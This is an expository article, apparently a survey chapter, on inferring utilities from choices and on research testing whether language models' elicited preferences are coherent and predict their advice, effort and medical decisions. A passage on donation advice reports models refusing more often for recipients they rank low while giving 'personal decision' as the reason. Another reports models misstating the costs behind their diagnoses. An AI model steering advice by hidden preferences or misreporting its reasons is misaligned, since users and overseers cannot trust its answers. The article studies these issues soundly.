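Abdel Sadek and colleagues then consider a Boltzmann learner, which chooses with logit noise according to its current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the true values over time. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and applies the logit formula in reverse. If a viewer has watched thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and the noise scale is 1, the observer would estimate that thrillers are worth log(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies log(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than documentaries. Early choices distort these frequencies, but they count for less as the record grows. If the learner's estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error approaches zero.

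This method recovers the rewards only up to a constant, and the observer has to know the noise scale. The guarantee also gets weaker as the rarest action becomes rarer. Skilled learners are therefore harder to learn from, because someone who now watches only thrillers no longer provides evidence about how comedies compare with documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real people do not choose with exact logit noise, and they only conjecture guarantees for two other measures of the observer's error.

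### Acting on several possible utilities

When several utility functions fit the evidence, an observer can assign a probability to each instead of picking one. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each candidate, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices if the agent had that utility function, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a man passes a doughnut shop on his way to a vegetarian café, and an observer starts with even odds on which he prefers. If he prefers doughnuts, he buys them 90% of the time. If he prefers the café, he gives in and buys doughnuts 60% of the time. The observer sees him buy doughnuts twice and go to the café once. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if he prefers doughnuts and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 if he prefers the café. The probability that he prefers the café is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.081) = 64%,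 even though he went there only once. If the observer instead assumes that a man who prefers the café gives in only 10% of the time, this probability falls to 10%.

More observations would help here, because the two candidates predict different frequencies. But observations can't distinguish between explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's opposites, so the observer's relative odds on any two such explanations stay the same as at the start.

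An assistant that orders the man's lunch can choose whatever has the highest utility on average across the candidates.

| Lunch | Utility if he prefers the café | Utility if he prefers doughnuts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Doughnuts | 0 | 10 | 3.6 |
| A small salad and a doughnut | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the assistant acted on the most likely candidate alone, it would order a salad. The mixed lunch has a higher average utility, though it is not the best choice under either candidate. Asking him first could be better still, with an average of 9 if asking reduces utility by 1 unit and he answers truthfully.

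These averages make sense only if the two candidates are on the same scale. Multiplying all the utilities in the doughnut column by ten doesn't change that candidate's preferences, and if we also multiply its noise by ten, it predicts the same purchases. But doughnuts now have an average of 36, compared with about 30 for the mixed lunch and 6.4 for the salad. Adding a constant to one column would not have changed the ranking, because all three averages would have shifted by the same amount. The two candidates are like the two travellers who had to share a pair of tickets, except that only one of the candidates describes a real person.

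Similar problems arise when we measure the distance between two reward functions. Skalse and Abate point out that if we subtract one from the other, a reward and its opposite look almost identical when all their values are tiny. Their measure therefore removes shaping from each reward and divides the result by its overall size before comparing the two.

An assistant could put its candidates on that scale before averaging, or give every candidate's best outcome 1 and its worst 0. These rules can lead to different decisions, since dividing by overall size gives each outcome less weight when many outcomes matter under a candidate. Setting the noise to 1 for every candidate also fixes a scale, but it assumes the man would be equally prone to error whichever lunch he preferred. The assistant can't tell from a record of his lunches which rule is right, because the predicted purchases are the same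 under all of them.

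## Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

An observer who infers an agent's goals from its actions has to guess what the agent believed and which options it considered. Researchers can study language models more directly through elicitation, which means describing two options and asking the model to choose. They can ask thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer influences the next. But the answers may depend on how the researchers ask.

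### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The prompt told the model to answer only "A" or "B", a format called forced choice because the model cannot answer that the two are equally good or that it has no view. For most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they also swapped the order of the options.

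They then fitted a random utility model of the kind Thurstone proposed. Each outcome has a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model picks whichever outcome draws the higher value. The chance that x beats y is

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and $10 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The denominator is then 1, and the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one allows the noise to differ between outcomes.

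Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about efficiently. The researchers began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the means and standard deviations to the answers. They then asked about pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted means and had appeared in few comparisons, fitted the model again, and repeated the process.

To test the fitted utility function, they used it to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting. A prediction is correct if the model more often picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility, so guessing would be right half the time. If the function gives the kayak an 84% chance and the model picks it only 55% of the time, the prediction still counts as correct. Held-out accuracy therefore measures how well a single ranking fits the choices, and a function can score highly even if the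 distances between its utilities are wrong. Accuracy also doesn't show what the ranking is based on, since a model that always picked the longer description would fit a utility function almost perfectly.

Larger models had higher held-out accuracy and fewer circular preferences. If each choice between two options were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, and found that a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models. This was true even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when one option was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the others were victories by particular candidates.

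### What forced choice can hide

Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models' preferences are more complete, but they measured how consistently a model picks the same outcome when the question is repeated and reordered. Someone who can't rank two careers but always goes with the more adventurous one when in doubt would look perfectly decisive by this measure. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" to mean the probability that the model's next token is one of the letters labelling the options. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76, and most of the other models scored close to 1. A model could score 1 on either measure and still have preferential gaps everywhere.

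In one example from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as a sign of indifference. As evidence, they show that averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, improves the held-out accuracy of many models.

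If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it would take the money at $3,100, but the example shows only that it takes the money at $10,000. The answers would be the same if the model had a preferential gap covering every amount from $2,000 to $8,000, and averaging would turn that gap into an even split too.

The problem is more serious when the choices are about human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure depends heavily on a, which measures how steeply utility rises with the number of lives. If the utility of one life is higher by d in the second country than in the first, that life is worth exp(d/a) lives in the first, where a comes from the first country's curve. When d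 is 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 if a is 1, and about 10 to 1 if a is 0.2.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth option in the middle, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. They conclude that the ranking comes largely from how the question is asked.

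Alternatively, developers may have trained the model to give the neutral answer to sensitive questions, and forcing a choice may get around this training. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favouring one country if asked outright. Averaging over both orders should cancel out random picks and a habit of answering "A", so the ranking does need some explanation. Still, a slight leaning that appears only when the model has no neutral answer is weak evidence that it would let ten people die to save one. A more informative test would offer the neutral answer alongside unequal numbers, such as ten lives in one country and one in another. A model that valued all lives equally would then save the ten.

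Even when a model can answer "Indifferent", that answer may not show indifference in the decision theorist's sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) reproduces Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model went back and forth about the missing interest rate, wrote several times that it was not sure, and answered "Indifferent". This looks more like a failure to form a view than a judgement that the two options are equally good. In another example, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" between $20 and $30 because it cannot receive money, but then picked the $30.

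### Improving one option in seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test whether a model becomes less likely to choose an option when the option gets better. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one property, such as the severity of a recession. They kept 100 of the 146 resulting "ladders", dropping those that GPT-5.5 did not put in the intended order and those in which it found strong evidence that something else had changed.

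They compared each of the seven steps with 30 fixed statements on other subjects. They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a statement gives a curve of seven choice rates, and each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes the main test if the rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the results for the six models that they tested both with reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it, where the model answers at once. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically significant upward trend.

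| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Rises, no reasoning | Rises, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |

The test is very strict because a curve fails if it falls at any of six steps, even if the drop is only from ten picks out of 20 to nine. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only 61% of curves would pass, close to the 60% average across all the models and settings tested. A less strict test gives a much more favourable result. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple function of the step number to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Given one comparison in which the model picked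 the ladder's statement and one in which it did not, the function gave the first a higher probability of that pick 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps.

The falls are still a problem for the idea of a single ranking. A model's preferences are circular if it picks step 4 over a statement, the statement over step 5, and step 5 over step 4. Models usually order the steps correctly when they compare them directly. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time. Even if all its mistakes were about neighbouring steps, it would have misordered only 3.5% of those pairs, which is too few to explain why 59% of its curves fall somewhere.

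A preferential gap doesn't explain a fall either, since the curve should be flat over the steps that the agent can't rank against the statement. The effect on the score depends on how the agent picks. If it always answers "A", its choice rate is exactly 50% at each step and the curve passes. If it tosses a coin for each answer and has no preference at any of the seven steps, chance variation makes the curve fall somewhere more than 99% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so models that answered immediately should mostly have repeated their answers, and many of their falls probably come from the changes in wording.

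Flat curves also make a high score hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, but only 58% of its curves clearly rose, so at least a fifth of its curves passed without a clear rise. Some of these may be sensible. A model that gives far more weight to global poverty than to its own finances should choose a fall in poverty over all seven versions of a pay rise. Others may come from gaps in the model's preferences or from always answering with the same letter, and the main test cannot distinguish between these three causes.

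Results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion and freedom in the text they learned from. But only four ladders covered life and species, three covered personal freedom and one covered religion, so this is weak evidence.

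Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they found no steady improvement with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Models more capable than any in these experiments have since come out and may behave differently.

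### The effect of order, menus and answer formats

Buchanan and Foster found more consistent preferences when they asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. When one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk than the other, all twelve models preferred it every time. Eleven models' preferences among three portfolios were transitive at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's were transitive 86% of the time.

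A simple utility function also described their attitudes to risk quite well. It gives a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, the value

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more caution. In the seven models whose logits the researchers could read, this function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps between portfolios. Every model was cautious, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen 3 14B has a β of about 0.003, which gives values of 5.6 and 8.9, so it should take the second. Ministral 3 8B has a β of about 0.011, which gives 4.5 and 0.5, so it should take the first.

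Buchanan and Foster chose a utility function with a β of 0.0045 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices it implies. They then estimated a β of 0.0046 from the model's choices between new portfolios.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that should not matter. The table shows three of the scores for half of the models. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant option |
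|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

For the second score, the researchers listed the same portfolio twice, as A and as B. A model that picks each letter half the time scores 1, and a model that always picks the same letter scores 0. The third score measures how much adding a clearly worse portfolio changes the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to a third.

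Always picking the same letter is harmless when the two portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it can matter when they are only similar. Suppose the model's utility for portfolio Y is 1 logit higher than for portfolio X, and being listed first adds 2 logits. The model then picks X 73% of the time when X is first, and Y 95% of the time when Y is first. Averaging the logit gaps over the two orders recovers the preference for Y, and Buchanan and Foster do this before they test transitivity. But if an investor asks only once, with X listed first, the model will probably recommend X.

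The answer format also affects models' choices. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose human answers they used for comparison.

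They found similar effects in a simulated hiring task, where the models judged pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural style, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Having them rate each letter separately instead of comparing the two also changed the results on three dimensions.

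### What reasoning changes

Five of the six models in the ladder experiment passed more often when they reasoned first, and GPT-5.4 Nano's pass rate more than doubled. The sixth model, GLM-4.5, saw its pass rate fall from 80% to 71%. In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves that clearly rose, so some of the improvement may have come from choices that responded less to the steps rather than following them more accurately.

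Tak and colleagues tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that those that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Their results for one small model, Qwen3-4B, suggest why. When it reasoned about a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. Anyone who always picks the higher expected value satisfies all four axioms. The model may have been applying a textbook formula, much as Carol divided her food budget in half. A formula for money does not help it choose between religious freedom and a cleaner environment.

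Qwen3-4B's preferences depended on the prompt even when it reasoned. When Tak and colleagues told it to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth much more on average than the sure amount. When they told it to be angry, it gambled even when the gamble was worth less. Its score on the axioms fell only modestly under these instructions. So a model's preferences can be fairly consistent under each of two prompts and still require a different utility function for each prompt.

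### Why the studies seem to disagree

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that their results did not depend on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. A small effect of wording could explain both these results and those of Khan and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues, which seem to contradict them.

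Suppose the utilities of 500 outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a change in wording can move the difference between any two of them by up to 3 points. Only about 6% of pairs are less than 3 points apart, so the change can reverse few comparisons between outcomes picked at random. Cycles will be rare, held-out accuracy will be high, and the utilities fitted under two different wordings will be almost perfectly correlated. But if the steps of a ladder are 2 points apart, the same change can reverse any neighbouring pair, and the fitted utility will fall somewhere on many ladders. Survey answers can also change easily if a model is near the boundary between "agree" and "disagree".

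This explanation is incomplete. In some models, adding an irrelevant portfolio changed the odds by far more than a small nudge would, and telling a model to be afraid changed its choices over a wide range of gambles. The studies also tested different models on different subjects, and portfolios described by two numbers are easier to rank consistently than statements about politics or religion.

If the explanation is broadly right, a fitted utility function is fairly reliable for choices between very different outcomes and much less reliable for close choices. Exchange rates depend on close choices. To find how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another, a researcher has to find the point at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. Near that point, the order of the options or the lack of a neutral answer can decide the choice.

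## Does a fitted utility function predict what a model does elsewhere?

Held-out accuracy measures how well a fitted utility function predicts a model's choices on new pairs of outcomes, but the model still answers in the format used for fitting. A developer who worries about a model's values wants to know what it will do when it writes a report or gives advice. A model that picks 60 giant pandas over one cockroach when asked might still write the same report or give the same advice whether or not pandas are at stake.

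### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank higher?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used the forced-choice method from *Utility Engineering* to fit each model's utilities for four kinds of outcome. Three were numbers of lives saved, among people of different religions, people of different nationalities and animals of different species, and the fourth was political policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

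The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie. The table leaves out ties and includes several other comparisons.

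| First text written for | Second text written for | First text wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Children's hospital, with a plea for effort | Children's hospital | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Children's hospital, by a "world-class" writer | Children's hospital, by a "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| High-ranked outcome | Children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
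| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked outcomes gave no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas telling the model to use "the maximum care and effort available to you" gave one in 25.

Without the effort comparison, the first result would be hard to interpret, because the models might already have been writing as well as they could, or the judges might have been unable to tell better texts from worse ones. Ackerman's post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that a strong plea for effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. A promised outcome was unlikely to raise them either, so the researchers looked for tasks on which models could do better when told to.

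Even at the top of its interval, the advantage of a high-ranked outcome is 3.6 percentage points above an even split, less than a seventh of the advantage from asking for effort. The 51.2% figure leaves out ties, and the judges judged more than half of the 8,400 pairs to be ties. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the figure to about 50.6%, so leaving ties out does not hide an effect.

### What the null result leaves open

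A utility maximiser would not necessarily write better for a higher-ranked outcome. If it has no reason to conserve effort, it should try as hard to save one panda as to save sixty, since either is better than saving none, and a plea for effort could not improve its writing. If it does have a reason to conserve effort, higher stakes should make more effort worthwhile. The models fit neither description, since a plea for effort improved their writing, but their texts for high-ranked outcomes were no better than those they wrote when the prompt named no outcome.

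The models may not have believed the promise. A commenter on Ackerman's post objected that a model can probably tell that the scenario is fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes, such as funding bioweapons research, appeared in the same kind of prompt and did make the writing worse. That is weak evidence of belief, because a model trained to avoid bioweapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it thinks the sponsor exists. Ackerman's stronger reply was that when the models reasoned before writing, their reasoning rarely showed suspicion and much more often treated the scenario as real. High-ranked outcomes did not improve their essays in those runs either.

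The harmful outcomes raise a different problem for the conclusion that utilities have no effect. A model would presumably rank them near the bottom, so the worse texts might show that very low utilities do matter. A maximiser would try to lose a competition if winning funded an outcome it considered worse than nothing happening. But a fitted utility function has no natural zero, so it doesn't show which outcomes those are.

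The main comparison provides weak evidence of this. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the text for the higher-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this advantage came entirely from policies and seemed to reflect poor work for the lowest-ranked ones rather than better work for the highest-ranked ones. Across all pairs, a larger gap did not reliably raise the win rate.

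Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found by forced choice are not evidence of incentives, but they acknowledge that other settings or newer models might give different results. Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour. A model could write equally well for every sponsor and still favour some when it decides whom to help.

### Advice, refusals and the choice of tasks

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for favouritism of this kind in five unnamed models from two companies. They had each model compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, and used its answers to rank the recipients. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice produced almost the same rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80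 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

The advice question closely resembles the preference question, so this result extends only slightly beyond the original data. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own rankings. Still, a user who asks for advice has not asked what the model prefers and may not realise that its preferences affect the answer. The reasons models give for refusing do not reliably reveal this influence. Three of the models called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of their refusals about the quarter of recipients they ranked highest, but in 51% to 61% of their refusals about the lowest quarter.

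The rankings had much less effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would raise money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate when the money went to recipients they ranked higher, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they had too few runs to detect a small one.

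Training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a task done well. Alternatively, the rankings might be shallow associations from the training data that affect an answer about charities but little else. The difference matters for safety because preferences that training only suppresses could reappear when it is unclear what being helpful requires.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar et al., 2026) seems to find a stronger link between preferences and performance. Five models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate conversations, they picked one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Ratings also correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model.

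But here the task itself varies, whereas Zhou and Ackerman changed only the consequences of success. As Ackerman points out in the comments, a low rating for counting to a billion may just be a forecast that the attempt will go badly. Nahum and colleagues also promised a $1,000 reward for one of the two tasks. Models chose that task more often, but prompts meant to motivate them did not consistently improve their work. In both studies, then, the link to models' choices is firmer than the link to their performance.

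How closely a model's preferences in one kind of choice match its preferences in another depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then compared the ranking from these stated preferences with a ranking from revealed preferences, inferred from the actions the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in every question, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out.

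This is what we would expect if many of the abstract comparisons were preferential gaps or near-ties. Forced answers to those comparisons would be arbitrary, so leaving them out would remove noise from the ranking. But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below. A ranking that predicts what a model does when it has to choose may therefore be little use for predicting what it does when it can decline. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that preferences fitted to elicited choices also mispredict how models play games, most consistently how much money they end up with.

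### One diagnosis, two explanations

In all these studies, the researchers told the models what each option would lead to. Outside such experiments, a model often has to act without knowing this, and its choice then depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences.

Suppose a model must either diagnose an illness or rule it out, and it diagnoses the illness. It may assign a 50% probability to the illness and treat a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm is a loss of 1, ruling out the illness has an expected loss of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But the model may instead assign a 10% probability to the illness and treat a missed illness as 18 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected losses are then 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so diagnosing the illness is again better.

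Observing more of a model's decisions may not show which probabilities and costs produced them. A model that minimises expected cost will diagnose an illness whenever the odds of illness, multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a missed illness to the cost of a false alarm, exceed 1. If one model's odds are always nine times another's and its cost ratio is a ninth as large, the two will make the same decision for every patient, but they need different corrections. Suppose 10% of a group of patients are ill, and the first model puts each patient's chance of illness at 50% while the second puts it at 10%. The first model overestimates the chance of illness. The second estimates it correctly but may set the cost of a missed illness too high.

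### Fitting the costs of medical errors

Yamin and colleagues wanted to estimate how models weigh missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. They asked models for the probability of illness in one conversation and for a decision in another, and treated the reported probabilities as the models' beliefs. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in babies.

They then calculated how often each model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given the probability it reported. The first column of the table uses the costs the model stated when asked, and the other columns use costs fitted to its decisions under each prompt.

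| Model | Stated costs | Fitted, ordinary prompt | Fitted, prompt includes the model's own probability | Fitted, prompt specifies costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the stated costs do, but they have an advantage because they are scored on the same decisions they were fitted to. A high score can also be easy to get. Under the ordinary prompt, some models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero fits that behaviour without showing that the model weighed anything.

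The models usually rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their diagnoses implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often cannot describe the objective behind their decisions. However, they asked the models what the relative costs "should be". A doctor may believe that missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and still not act that way. The models' answers could likewise be ideals that they fail to follow, rather than mistaken reports of what they do. Either way, a hospital could not rely on those answers to predict the models' diagnoses.

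### Do models act on the probabilities they report?

The fitted costs are only as accurate as the reported probabilities. Suppose the model acts on a 10% chance of illness but reports 50%, and exaggerates the odds ninefold for every other patient too. The observer will conclude that it treats a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm, when the true figure is 18 times.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested reported probabilities on the same models and medical tasks without assuming how bad each kind of error is. If a reported probability includes all the information the model has about whether a patient is ill, the model's decision should add none. Suppose a model reports 30% for a large group of patients. If half of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, but only a fifth of the others, its decisions must have used information missing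 from its reports.

One statistical test found such leftover information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was usually modest. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% or 6% on average for three of the models, and by 15% for Llama.

A second test checks whether a model's choices shift towards actions better suited to ill patients as its reported probability of illness rises. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama's decisions about fever. The other six results were compatible with no shift at some levels of probability.

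Neither test would detect the ninefold exaggeration, because the inflated reports still put the patients in the right order and differ between patients wherever the true beliefs do. In the study of costs, Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the reported probabilities and found that errors of about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. But a consistent exaggeration doesn't cancel out the way random errors partly do.

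Reports can also stay the same while a model's actions change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 682 moments at which an agent's preferred action changed. At least one of the agent's six reports about its current situation changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, at only 14 of those moments.

### Predicting the effect of a new prompt

In the medical study, Yamin and colleagues also tested whether fitted costs could predict decisions under a different prompt. In one version, they told the models what each error should cost. The models' fitted costs usually moved towards these targets, but often undershot or overshot them. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to get close, though its cost ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases.

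For each set of target costs, the researchers predicted how much the instruction would reduce the harm from a model's errors if the model adopted those costs and kept its beliefs. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, so the fitted costs had some predictive value. The correlation rose to 0.91 with costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction, but those costs can't be used to forecast the decisions because they are estimated from them.

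In another version, they gave the models accurate probabilities of illness and predicted the effect assuming the costs would stay the same. This time the correlation was −0.26. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, even if it was their own earlier estimate, so the fitted cost of deferring rose. Yamin and colleagues infer that a prompt intended to change a model's beliefs can also change its effective preferences.

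Some of the apparent change in preferences may come from models copying the sample answer that each prompt included to show the format. In the ordinary prompt, the sample answer was that the model could not decide, while in the prompts with a probability it was that the model could.

Newer models may also be more stable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability at which models switch from one action to another under different descriptions of equivalent decisions. The description changed the switching point in weaker models but had little effect in the strongest ones. For the strongest models, a cost ratio fitted under one description would therefore be more likely to hold under another.

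## What happens to game theory when players lack exact utility functions?

An error in one agent's utility function can also make predictions about other agents wrong, if each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theory, which studies such situations, usually assumes that every player ranks all the outcomes, maximises a single utility function without error, and knows what the other players want.

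### Where utilities enter a game

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoffs are utilities. Suppose Rosa and Tom fish in the same lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily. In the table, Rosa's payoff comes first.

| | Tom fishes lightly | Tom fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa fishes lightly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
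| Rosa fishes heavily | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest utility, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody can gain by switching alone. For both Rosa and Tom, fishing heavily is the best response to anything the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to fish heavily, and each gets a utility of 1.

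We could find this equilibrium from the order of each player's payoffs alone. The distances between payoffs start to matter when players choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, defined its payoff as expected utility, which requires the cardinal utilities of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

In one version of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 3 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails. The hider gets 1 if the coins differ. All other payoffs are 0. Whatever the coins show, one player would rather have shown the other side, so in equilibrium both players must randomize, and each must be indifferent between heads and tails. If the hider shows heads with probability q, the matcher expects 3q from heads and 1 − q from tails, which are equal when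 q is 1/4. The hider is indifferent when the matcher shows heads half the time.

If two heads were worth 9 to the matcher instead of 3, the matcher would rank the outcomes in the same order, but the hider would show heads only 10% of the time. The matcher would still show heads half the time. A mistake about one player's utilities can therefore lead to a wrong prediction of the other player's behaviour.

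Economists also use utilities to judge outcomes. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The outcome where Rosa and Tom both fish heavily is off the frontier, because they would both be better off fishing lightly. This judgement requires only each player's own ranking of the outcomes.

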